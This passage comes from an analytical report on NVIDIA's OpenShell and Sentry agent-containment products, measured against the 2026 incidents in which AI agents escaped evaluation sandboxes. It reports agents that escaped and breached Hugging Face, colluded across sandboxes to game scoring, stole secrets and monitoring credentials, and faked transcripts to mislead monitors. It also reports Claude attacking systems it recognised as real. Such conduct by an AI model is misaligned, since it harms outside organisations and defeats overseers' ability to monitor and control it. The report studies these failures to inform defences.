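NVIDIA tested the approval process in an adversarial experiment, using an AI model to review the proposals. Biometric Update reports that "challenger" agents tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. The reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and no agent wrote to the repository.

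This is encouraging, mainly because a second check caught the reviewer's mistake. The reviewer made a decision about every 78 seconds over nine hours of sessions, and some mistakes seem inevitable at that rate, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

But Biometric Update doesn't report why OpenShell rejected the policy. If it did so because of the write authority, the safeguard worked as intended. A correctly written version might have passed if the only problem was that the proposal was malformed. Either way, the second check had to correct only one mistaken approval, which is very little evidence of how reliable it is.

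One mistake in 416 decisions is an error rate of 0.24%, but a customer would care more about the share of dangerous proposals that the reviewer approved. If only 20 of the proposals had asked for write access, the reviewer would have missed 5% of them. The published results also don't include the number of harmless proposals that the reviewer refused, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have protected the repository perfectly but made the agents useless.

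The sample is also small. As with Copilot's 12 rootkits, the true failure rate could be about 22% even with no failures in 12 sessions. Two hours is also a short test for agents that NVIDIA expects to work for hours or days.

NVIDIA ran the test on its own software, with only one target. The agents could succeed only by gaining write access, so the result is weak evidence about whether they could have leaked files they were allowed to read or escaped through a kernel flaw. The software may also have been a prototype, since one of the OpenShell research notes listed beside Watson's, dated 27 August and about automatic policy approval, is titled "Adversarial prototype". The reported experiment didn't include Sentry.

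### Anderson's tests on the host

OpenShell does best on Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. The kernel checks access to files, the supervisor checks network requests, and the limits apply to every program the agent starts. The Codex sandbox that Bolin described, by contrast, covers only one tool. OpenShell also has an advantage over a DPU because it can stop an agent from deleting a file on the host, an action that may never reach the network card. However, the coverage depends on the installation. On Kubernetes, the barrier around the sandbox works only if the operator's networking software enforces the rules it receives, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify this.

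The requirement that nobody can tamper with the mechanism is harder for OpenShell to meet. NVIDIA claimed in March that an agent can't override its constraints "even if compromised". That is plausible unless the kernel is compromised too. With Docker, a popular program for running containers, the agent and the supervisor run in separate containers that normally share one kernel, so an agent that exploited a serious kernel flaw could take control of both containers. A virtual machine offers better protection because the agent gets its own kernel and would have to break out of the virtual machine as well. Kubernetes runs the supervisor separately and might place it on another server, but an agent that controlled its own server could still try to remove the network barrier there.

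Separate hardware is therefore meant mainly to add protection against tampering. It doesn't help with verification, since both layers depend on Linux, and the policy prover checks only the rules.

A second layer also can't correct a bad policy if the operator copies the same policy onto it. The card would add more protection if somebody else wrote its rules. For example, a company's security team could give the card a short list of destinations that no agent may contact, even if the agent's own policy allows them.

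## What the 2026 containment failures show

None of the experiments described so far put a DPU between a highly capable agent and the open internet. In the summer of 2026, several organizations found out what such agents can do when the barriers around them fail. One case was the breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data sets. At the September press briefing, NVIDIA's Justin Boitano said that the company's platform "could have stopped the breach."

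In the Associated Press's *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), Boitano based the claim on "what we know" and added the condition "if it was being used in frontier labs for model evaluation early on". He was also talking about the whole platform, including OpenShell, not just Sentry. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in making the claim, and a further one because it was buying Hugging Face. Nobody can rerun the July breach with the platform installed, but the reports on it are detailed enough to test parts of the claim.

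### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages from an internal service that did. From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its production servers and copy private data.

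The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those were probably impossible. Agents in separate sandboxes found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

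The 17,000 figure from the press briefing is a count of logged events, not agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to "more than 17,000 recorded events". Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline from the company, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. That is an average of about 25 recorded actions per attacking agent.

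The number of agents matters more for containment. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them, so a watchdog would have had to pick out a few per cent while all of them were carrying out hacking exercises, as instructed. A detector that looks for suspicious programs, as Argus does, would have found this unusually hard.

METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe those tools as often unreliable. Our knowledge of the barriers therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

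### Where a card could have helped

Whether a DPU could have stopped the agents depends partly on which server it was in. A DPU in the servers that ran the agents would have seen requests to the package service, which the agents had permission to use. OpenAI already had a roughly similar barrier. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. This is good evidence that a barrier outside the agent's machine can hold after the agent has taken over the machine. But the agent then got out through the package service, and a DPU applying the same rules in the same place would presumably have allowed this too.

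A card in the servers that ran the package service would have been more useful. That service had a narrow purpose, so an operator could have allowed the few outside addresses it needed and blocked the rest. The first outside page the agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, which probably would not have been allowed. NVIDIA recommends this approach, called "default-deny", along with automatic quarantine, for runs of frontier models without guardrails.

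Software on the same servers could have enforced the list, but the agents eventually took those servers over. They ran their own code inside the package service on 13 July, and on 19 July they gained full control of a server underneath it. They could then have changed any rules that the server applied to itself. The agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring software. The rules on a separate, default-deny network barrier would have stayed in place throughout, which is the best argument for Boitano's claim.

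The separation would have had to cover the passwords for managing the DPUs. On 19 July, the agents read 956 secrets from a central OpenAI secrets store. If that store had held the DPU management password, the agents might have been able to rewrite the DPUs' rules without attacking the DPUs themselves.

METR's findings also support keeping records away from the host. Some agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although every instance it saw was a small test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing whether they refer to the same logs. A DPU's record of network traffic would help settle such questions, though only for commands that produced traffic.

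OpenAI has since accepted much of the principle behind NVIDIA's design. It now runs its high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network isolation, with controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI describes these controls as network gateways and firewalls, which don't have to run on a DPU. A firewall on a separate machine could have applied the same default-deny list to the package service in July.

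### What the rules would have allowed

The best argument against the claim is that a barrier enforces only the rules it is given, and OpenAI's recent experience shows that the right rules are hard to write. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, OpenAI's staff found that somebody had taken it over. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and limited the kinds of requests that agents could make to it. The people who wrote these new rules knew that agents had just abused the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the rules failed to keep agents from reaching the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

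A default-deny list would have been stricter, but OpenAI might have included Hugging Face among the allowed sites. AI developers routinely get data sets from the site, and some of OpenAI's other research runs had controlled internet access through which agents reached it in May. With the site allowed, the card would have had to distinguish an attack from an ordinary visit, even though the agents were using valid credentials and encrypted some of the data they moved. Schneier's quotation shows that Hugging Face deciphered most of the agents' encrypted instructions, but only afterwards, with the help of an AI model and logs recovered from a machine the agents had used. A proxy checking each request as it passed would have had much less information.

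Boitano's hypothetical assumes different hardware as well as a different policy. At least part of OpenAI's research environment ran in a public cloud, where the provider normally chooses and controls the network cards. Sentry launched 11 weeks after the breach, and at launch it was available only on NVIDIA's own servers.

OpenShell might have helped, since it can restrict requests to the package service by method and path and keep credentials away from the agent. But METR notes that the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to use their main message board. A policy that let them do their work could easily have also let them post messages.

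The platform could plausibly have stopped the breach if OpenAI had installed it around the package service with a short list of permitted addresses, but the reports don't support the claim that it would have. Most of the protection would also have come from the list, which a customer could enforce with cheaper equipment.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

The breach gives little support to NVIDIA's emphasis on milliseconds. The agents first gained internet access on 8 July and first stole data from Hugging Face about three days later, on 11 July. A response within a few hours would have been fast enough to prevent the theft.

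Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also received warnings well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognize the significance of the message board.

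Most of the exposure time was due to the delay in deciding to act. An automatic quarantine could have removed that delay, but only if someone had switched the quarantine on. The staff who decided on 27 June that the run could continue might well have configured a DPU only to raise alerts, particularly as scanning a network is normal for an agent in a hacking test.

The events of 19 July make a better case for an automatic response. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, the agents read the 956 secrets and took control of the server under the package service. Cutting them off at the first alert would have prevented both. Under its new procedures, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't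 establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is a big improvement, but an automatic quarantine could still help in the most serious cases.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model to sort through its security alerts. METR reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, more than two days after the first theft. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, which it ran on its own machines. Anyone choosing an AI classifier for a DPU should check that it will process attack commands, because a model that refuses would be useless during an attack.

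### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations in total. The earliest of these runs took place in April, and Anthropic found all six on 23 and 24 July. The two organizations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

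Claude reached the internet without breaking out of its test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the AI evaluation company whose environment it was, had left the test machines connected. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

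Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. That seems a fair description of how Claude got online, but less fair for the four runs in which Claude recognized that the system was real and kept going.

A DPU at the edge of Irregular's network could have blocked all six runs, because the intended policy was to allow no internet access. Only about one run in 23,500 went wrong, so most of a behavioural detector's alarms would probably have been false. A ban on outside connections is well suited to such rare events because enforcing it doesn't require judging behaviour.

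But someone would have had to configure the card to block internet access, and the same misunderstanding that left the machines online could have led an administrator to allow access on the card. A card that blocked everything by default would have given better protection, because the agents would have stayed offline if an administrator forgot to configure it. An ordinary firewall can have the same default. A much simpler precaution is to try opening an outside web page from the test machine before the run begins. Anthropic lists checking the internet connections beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

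### The UK institute's runs and OpenAI's September case

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reportedly found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had allowed internet access in these runs, so this is the hardest of the four cases for a network barrier. NVIDIA's summary of the summer's incidents mentions unsanctioned actions "involving people and infrastructure" but doesn't describe each one. If an agent is allowed to send email, a message to a stranger looks much like a message to someone it has good reason to contact. A DPU could have stopped such actions only if someone had written rules beforehand about particular sites, accounts or recipients.

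OpenAI had another failure on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The query had to leave OpenAI's network, so a DPU at the boundary could have checked it, and a short list of permitted addresses would probably have excluded a chatbot. OpenAI had published its plans for tighter network controls almost a month earlier, so its barriers still had a gap even when it had strong reason to get them right.

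| Case | Did the action cross a link where a DPU could sit? | Would a plausible policy have forbidden it? | Enforcement or configuration? | How long did it go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes, on the way out of the package service | Probably, if Hugging Face was not a permitted site | Both: agents exploited software flaws, and the service could reach too much | 11 days from internet access to the alert of 19 July, despite earlier warnings |
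| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes, at the edge of the test network | Yes, a ban on internet access | Configuration | About three months for the earliest |
| UK AI Security Institute's runs | Yes for actions over the internet; unknown for each of the 19 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training run of 20 September | Yes, on the way to the chatbot | Probably | Apparently enforcement; the exact cause is unknown | Unknown, but five days at most |

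The column on links favors NVIDIA partly because of how people discover incidents. An agent that breaks into another company's systems has to use a network, and the victim may notice, while an agent that deletes files on its own host may leave no evidence that outsiders can see. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of harmful actions would cross a DPU.

The sample is also biased toward barriers that failed, because a barrier that works seldom leads to an incident report. We know that OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection on 9 July only because the agent later found another way out.

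### Testing a claim about a device that wasn't there

Incidents can show that a missing device couldn't have blocked a harmful action, because the action never crossed the link where the device would have been. Incidents also show which routes a barrier has to cover. Before July, a customer planning to install DPUs might have put them only in the servers that run agents. The breach shows that the supporting services need DPUs at least as much.

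It is much harder to use an incident to show that a device would have worked, because anyone who knows how the attack went can write a policy that stops it. A fairer test would use a policy written by someone who hadn't read the incident reports.

OpenAI has made similar claims for its own safeguards, with somewhat better evidence, because it tested some of them on the models or records involved. It ran its automatic reviewer, an AI model that checks risky tool calls, on recorded runs from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It also repeated the evaluation with the harness and instructions it gives customers, and says that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted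 staff more than a day before the breach. It calls the first two results preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its full set of safeguards works, because they are its own products and it attributes the breach partly to reduced safeguards.

NVIDIA could do something similar by replaying recorded traffic from the incident through Sentry, if OpenAI agreed to share the traffic. The replay would show which requests Sentry blocks under a given policy and how many of those are legitimate. It wouldn't show what the agents would have done next, because recorded traffic doesn't change in response to a block. In July, the agents responded to a refused connection by finding another route.

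A live test would be more convincing. Testers could rebuild the environment on an isolated network, including the flawed package service and imitations of the outside sites, and let capable agents work on impossible tasks for several days. They could run the test with a DPU, with an ordinary firewall applying the same list, and with neither. Comparing the first two would show whether the DPU adds anything beyond the firewall. NVIDIA's own guidance says that security claims should state "the exact paths covered, assumptions made, and exclusions". Boitano's claim, as reported, includes one assumption and no paths, and a test like this would supply the missing details.

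## Evidence on dependence and lock-in

A customer who wants to monitor AI agents from outside the host still has to decide how far to rely on NVIDIA for this. The risk is lock-in, where switching suppliers costs so much that customers stay when they would otherwise leave. Sentry is only a few months old, so hardly anyone can have tried to leave it. The evidence therefore comes from hardware requirements, press releases and Cisco's experience supporting chips from two makers.

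### The chip, the framework and the server

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, so its customers depend on that chip. The hardware layer is proprietary and works only on NVIDIA equipment, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*, a Romanian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting. The Free Press Journal's *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'* says this is the case "for now".

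Customers also depend on DOCA, the software framework for BlueField cards. Even under a generous DOCA licence, somebody would have to rewrite the parts of Sentry that use BlueField's circuits before it could run on an AMD card. The licence matters more for whether a customer may modify the software, keep using it after a support contract ends, or publish test results, and a buyer should settle those terms first. Tower's foundation, Envoy, and Open Policy Agent also run on ordinary servers, so those parts of Sentry would be easier to replace than Argus and Flow, which rely much more on the card.

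The dependence on whole NVIDIA servers seems most likely to weaken. The September design used Vera Rubin systems. In December NVIDIA announced the Vera RTX PRO Server, a smaller, air-cooled machine that includes BlueField-4. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will sell it, but the CPU, GPUs, network cards and DPU all still come from NVIDIA. Earlier BlueField cards went into ordinary x86 servers, so NVIDIA could probably support Sentry outside its own systems if it wanted to.

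Anyone buying hardware now for a later version of Sentry also risks promised features arriving late or never. In the small print of its October release, NVIDIA says many of the products described will come on a "when-and-if-available basis", and it disclaims liability for late or missing features. Such wording is common in the industry, but it means the customer bears the cost if a feature never arrives.

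### An operator with Intel or AMD servers

A company that runs coding agents on Intel or AMD servers with ordinary network cards can use OpenShell, which isn't limited to NVIDIA's processors. But in September NVIDIA said only that OpenShell "can be extended" to Arm and Intel platforms, so the company should ask which configurations NVIDIA tests.

The company's policies carry over because they are text files that don't refer to a processor. OpenShell's logs, which come from software on the host, also carry over. *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that operators can connect their own computing resources, credential stores and monitoring systems.

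Sentry does not carry over, so the company would lose the ability to read host memory, the rules built into the card's circuits and the records stored outside the host. These make up the layer that should keep working after an agent has taken over a server, though the layer the company would keep has better evidence behind it.

It could recover part of that protection with a gateway, such as two separate machines running Envoy on the only route out of the network. An agent that controlled its host still couldn't change the gateway's rules. A gateway can't read a host's memory and may struggle to distinguish two agents on one server, but it would cost far less than replacing 200 servers.

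OpenShell also became less dependent on NVIDIA in November, when the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes, accepted it as a project in its entry-level category, "Sandbox" (CNCF, 2026). According to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026), the organizations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it.

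The Apache licence already let anyone copy and modify the code. In March, Ashley noted in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (2026) that if OpenShell stalled, someone else could turn a copy into the standard. The donation also gives outsiders a say in the main version, but how much depends on who writes and approves the code.

That may matter if NVIDIA's priorities change. ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had championed open source at NVIDIA, resigned two days after the donation. A foundation can keep OpenShell going when NVIDIA's management changes, but NVIDIA alone decides what happens to Sentry.

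### What it costs to switch

The cost of leaving a watchdog like Sentry has three parts:

switching cost = new hardware + rewritten integrations + repeated safety testing.

New hardware means cards and perhaps whole servers. Integrations are the connections to a company's other systems. For example, ServiceNow's AI Passport sends policies to both OpenShell and Sentry. A company that relied on AI Passport would need an equivalent for its new card.

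The total switching cost limits how much a supplier can overcharge. If switching costs $3 million and the servers have five years left, the supplier could charge about $600,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the customer would save money by leaving. These figures are invented, but they show why even a customer who never leaves should care about the switching cost.

A safety layer is harder to replace than an ordinary network feature because it is harder to test. If a company installs a faulty load balancer, which spreads requests among servers, its websites slow down and administrators put the old one back. But when there are no attacks, a watchdog that would miss every attack looks the same as one that would catch them all, so the company has to attack the new watchdog to find out whether it works.

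To be 95% confident that a watchdog misses fewer than 1% of a certain kind of attack, testers need 299 independent attempts without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. For a miss rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. They need a separate series of attempts for each route out of the server. A company that switches cards can't reuse the old card's results, because the new card may read memory differently or fail open where the old one failed closed. Before letting the new watchdog quarantine agents automatically, the company would also need to run it on legitimate work for a while to measure how often it raises false alarms.

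Only the extra testing counts as a cost of switching suppliers, because a careful company would repeat many of the tests anyway after a major update from its existing supplier. It can also reuse its attack scripts if it wrote them to work with any supplier's product. A customer can therefore do more in advance to reduce the cost of testing than any other part of the switching cost. A company could save money by skipping the tests, but it wouldn't know whether the new watchdog worked.

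### What Cisco found when it supported two chips

The best available figures on portability come from Cisco, which runs its Hypershield firewall on AMD chips in network switches and on BlueField cards in servers. According to a summary of a talk by Cisco's Javed Asghar, published by Tech Field Day, which hosts technical presentations by vendors, Cisco wrote a common layer of features that hides most differences between the chips. It still has to customize code for each chip in P4, a language for programming packet-handling hardware.

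Asghar said that this customization adds 20% to 40% to the development work and leaves a gap of one to three months between releases for the two chips. The extra work is substantial but much less than writing the firewall again would take, which is evidence that software of this kind can be moved to another chip.

Cisco's figures probably understate the work needed to move Sentry. Cisco planned for more than one chip, and a firewall mostly matches packets against rules, which many cards can do, while Argus also has to interpret the memory of a running kernel. The figures are Cisco's own estimate of the supplier's development work, and they exclude a customer's new hardware and repeated testing.

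The gap between releases matters more in security than in most software, because attackers who learn of a new protection on one chip could have up to three months to attack the other chip before it gets the same protection. Asghar's figures are for features, though, and Cisco may well fix urgent flaws faster.

Speed also limits the choice between Cisco's smart switches and BlueField cards. The switches can protect smaller systems, but not the 400- and 800-gigabit traffic of newer ones, so Cisco moved the firewall into the servers. A customer who wanted to avoid BlueField could use the switches and accept the lower capacity, or look for another maker's card.

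### Other makers' cards

Several companies have cards or chips that take networking and storage work off the host. The companies developed these products mainly to improve performance and isolate cloud customers from one another, and launched none of them as a tool for monitoring AI agents.

| Alternative | Who can use it | What it offers for containing agents |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Pensando | Buyers of AMD's cards, or of switches with AMD's chips | Firewall rules and separation of customers, outside the host |
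| Intel's infrastructure processing units | Buyers of Intel's cards; Google co-designed one for its cloud | Programmable traffic rules, and processor cores for an operator's own software |
| AWS Nitro | AWS customers | Firewall rules that programs on the customer's server can't bypass |
| Microsoft's Azure Boost | Azure customers | Networking and storage functions separate from the customer's virtual machine |
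| Google's Titanium | Google Cloud customers | Similar functions, partly on the card designed with Intel |

An operator could put a proxy for model calls on an AMD or Intel card, but would have to build and test much of what NVIDIA claims to supply. Cloud customers normally can't install their own watchdog on the provider's card, so they depend on the provider instead of NVIDIA.

A customer who mainly needs a short list of permitted addresses has a much easier choice, because a cloud firewall or a rival's card can enforce one. Such a list might have contained the Hugging Face breach. Sentry's features for interpreting an agent's behaviour are harder to replace, but less evidence supports them.

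Cloud companies are adding software controls for agents too. Futurum, the research firm where Ashley works, says Google's Agent Compute Engine has a sandbox that keeps credentials for other systems out of reach, much as OpenShell does. Ashley wrote in March that the following year would determine whether cloud providers matched OpenShell or left this layer to NVIDIA. Google may do some of both, since NVIDIA says the two companies are connecting OpenShell to Agent Substrate, a Google-led project for running long-lived agents on Kubernetes.

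Common interfaces could make it easier to change cards. The Open Programmable Infrastructure project, which the Linux Foundation started in 2022 with NVIDIA and Intel among its founding members, defines shared commands for tasks such as configuring a card's storage, network and encryption. A company that used these commands would have fewer integrations to rewrite. But a rival's card still couldn't detect a suspicious process unless someone had written the software for it. A shared format for alerts and quarantine orders would help more, because a company could keep its response procedures when it changed cards.

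### The case for one supplier

A company that designs the chip and the software together can prepare both for the same launch. TechTarget's *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure* reports Barkley's claim that NVIDIA can have a validated version of its Kubernetes software ready on the day a new GPU generation ships. If NVIDIA did the same for Sentry, its customers would avoid the delay that Cisco's customers face.

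A single supplier can also reduce the work of making products fit together. In March, VentureBeat examined five security vendors' products for NVIDIA's agent software and found that the announcements left several jobs to the customer. The customer has to combine the records from different systems, check whether one vendor's update changes how another's product behaves, and decide what happens when CrowdStrike's and Cisco's tools disagree about the same prompt. With several vendors, each can also blame the others when something goes wrong.

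Buying Sentry would solve only part of this. NVIDIA's platform relies on many of the same partners for identity checks, threat detection and other functions, so customers would still have several suppliers. How far NVIDIA is accountable for a failure also depends on the contract, because having one supplier doesn't by itself oblige that supplier to pay for the damage.

The most practical argument is that some customers will already own the hardware. Financiarul reports that NVIDIA presents installation as a simple software update for organizations that already use its recent equipment. A rival would have to be good enough to justify buying and installing another card. Using hardware they already own saves customers money, but it can also lead to lock-in that nobody chose. A company might pick a server for its GPUs, switch on the watchdog that comes with it, and a few years later have procedures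 and test results that apply only to that watchdog.

### The case against

If a company uses the whole platform, NVIDIA supplies the processors that run its agents, much of the runtime that confines them and the watchdog that checks the runtime. NVIDIA also benefits when customers run more agents. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) points out that broad restrictions on AI, or a halt in its development, would probably reduce NVIDIA's sales. This interest could in principle influence small decisions, such as whether Sentry blocks a doubtful action by default or only reports it. There is no sign that it has, and a public failure of the watchdog would also reduce NVIDIA's sales. Customers can partly protect themselves by choosing their own settings.

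NVIDIA has itself warned against concentrating security in too few systems. In July it asked whether the defences of important infrastructure would sit "inside a few opaque systems" or use open models (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). NVIDIA was arguing for open AI models and wasn't discussing DPUs, but its reasoning also applies to Sentry, because customers would rely on Sentry when their other controls had failed.

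A flaw in a widely used product can also affect all its users at once. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) gives the example of NVIDIAScape, a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that the security company Wiz disclosed in 2025. The flaw allowed a program to escape from its container, and Kerravala argues that such a flaw puts the whole industry at risk because NVIDIA's code lies beneath nearly every AI workload. The flaw was in host software, not in BlueField, and far fewer organizations can be running Sentry today. Popular software also attracts more researchers looking for flaws, but it gives attackers more reason to look for them too.

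The argument is stronger when one supplier provides both layers of defence. Suppose, using invented percentages, that OpenShell and Sentry each fail to stop 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 attacks. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that affects both, they will fail together about 11 times in 10,000. Engineers use this model, called the beta-factor model, for backup systems in nuclear plants and elsewhere.

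OpenShell and Sentry could share several such causes. Both run on Linux, and NVIDIA's engineers may make the same mistaken assumption in both. An attacker who compromised the company's internal systems might also be able to tamper with updates to both. A rival's card would probably run Linux too, so switching suppliers would remove only some of the shared causes.

A middle course is to run another company's security software on BlueField. VentureBeat reports that Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS inspects traffic there, and Cisco's firewall is another option. The customer still depends on the chip and NVIDIA's basic software for it, but the watchdog then comes from a different company than most of the runtime. The customer can also replace the watchdog more easily without replacing the hardware.

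### Who joined, and what "working with" covers

NVIDIA named Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce and SpaceXAI among the more than 100 organizations at the September launch. HotHardware listed AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta as missing. Financiarul listed Amazon, Google and Apple as missing, but said Arm and Intel supported the initiative. The two outlets may differ on Intel because the launch release says OpenShell can be extended to Intel processors but doesn't name Intel as a partner.

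By October, NVIDIA was listing AWS, Google Cloud, Meta and OpenAI among those "working with" its reference architecture. The phrase covers very different commitments.

| What the organization does | Examples from NVIDIA's announcements |
|---|---|
| Connects its product to the hardware layer | Anthropic (BlueField), ServiceNow (Sentry) |
| Runs or supports DOCA with its own software | Red Hat |
| Builds OpenShell into a product, or connects a product to it | SAP, Salesforce |
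| Uses the platform for its own agents and models | SpaceXAI |
| Sells servers or cloud services that support the platform | Dell, HPE, Lenovo, CoreWeave |
| Collaborates on shared open-source safety technology | Citi, JPMorganChase |
| Makes models that customers can run agents with on OpenShell | Google, Meta, OpenAI |

Making a compatible model requires very little commitment. Ashley notes that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran unmodified inside OpenShell in March, six months before the platform launched.

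OpenAI was evidently contributing to the technical work, although it didn't publicly join the initiative in September. According to Financiarul, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company supported NVIDIA's work, and TechCrunch reported that the two were working together on agent security, including OpenShell. The Free Press Journal likewise says that OpenAI was missing from the public list, although both companies described it as involved.

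HotHardware attributes the absences to competition in AI chips. That may explain AMD's absence, but Microsoft also designs AI chips and joined at launch. OpenAI may also have been absent because it runs its own security consortium, Defense Factory, which Anthropic, AWS and Google support. A company's absence also doesn't reliably predict what it will do next. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reported that Anthropic had stayed out of NVIDIA's earlier alliance in July, but Anthropic was a leading partner in September.

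Hugging Face is also on the list, but NVIDIA had agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion earlier that month. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the platform would have caught OpenAI's agents before Hugging Face did, though he told readers to treat this claim with caution. As a victim of the attack, he knew more about it than most, but his endorsement isn't independent because he was selling his company to the platform's maker.

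Financiarul reports that Hugging Face has contributed a feature to the platform, meant to detect agents misusing websites they are allowed to visit. A list of permitted addresses can't do this, so the feature could be valuable if it works. NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face extends its reach beyond the chips and the monitoring system to the site where many developers get their models. Customers who wanted an independent assessment of NVIDIA's safety layer would have one fewer company to ask.

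## Evidence on auditing a closed enforcement layer

An independent assessor of NVIDIA's safety layer would need to check the source code, whether the software customers receive matches that code, which software is running now, which policy is in force, and what the logs record. Outsiders can begin all five checks for OpenShell without NVIDIA's help. They mostly can't do this for Sentry, although NVIDIA has published a fair amount about how an earlier BlueField card proves which firmware it has loaded.

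### Source code and shipped software

OpenShell's source code and its history are public. NVIDIA directs users to a record of every change, the reviewers' discussions, and a comparison of any two versions, so an auditor doesn't have to reread the whole program after each update. But public code may not have been examined thoroughly. In March, Ashley named third-party security audits as one of two things OpenShell still lacked for adoption by large businesses. The donation to the CNCF could help, because the foundation requires an independent security audit before a project can reach its top level, though not at the entry level, where OpenShell is now.

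Parts of Sentry come from open-source projects with different licences. The Linux licence obliges NVIDIA to offer customers the source code of any modified kernel it ships to them. Envoy's licence lets NVIDIA keep its changes private, so an auditor could read all of Envoy without learning what NVIDIA altered to make Tower. It isn't clear whether NVIDIA has published any of Sentry's own code. HotHardware directs readers curious about "OpenShell or Sentry" to NVIDIA's GitHub page, but describes only OpenShell as fully open source.

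An auditor who has read the source code still has to confirm that the download contains the same program. The best method is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source and get an identical file. OpenShell offers weaker evidence. According to NVIDIA's *Verify the Contents of Published OpenShell Images*, the gateway and supervisor come with a list of the software packages inside them and a record of the source version and build platform. If someone discovers a flaw in a package, customers can check the list to see whether they have that package. But the project's own build system produces both records, so an attacker who controlled that system could falsify them.

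The project also rebuilds the software for each stable release, so a customer who downloads a numbered version gets a different build from the one that went through qualification. The two probably behave the same, but without reproducible builds nobody can confirm this by comparing the files. A cautious customer can instead download the qualified build, which the project keeps available under a label derived from the source version.

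NVIDIA does more for a separate project called AICR. It signs the build records and stores them in Rekor, a log that anyone can search, according to NVIDIA's *supply chain verification*. If customers accepted only builds listed in such a log, an attacker could not give one customer a special version without listing it publicly. NVIDIA could do the same for Sentry without publishing the source code.

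### The policy in force and the logs

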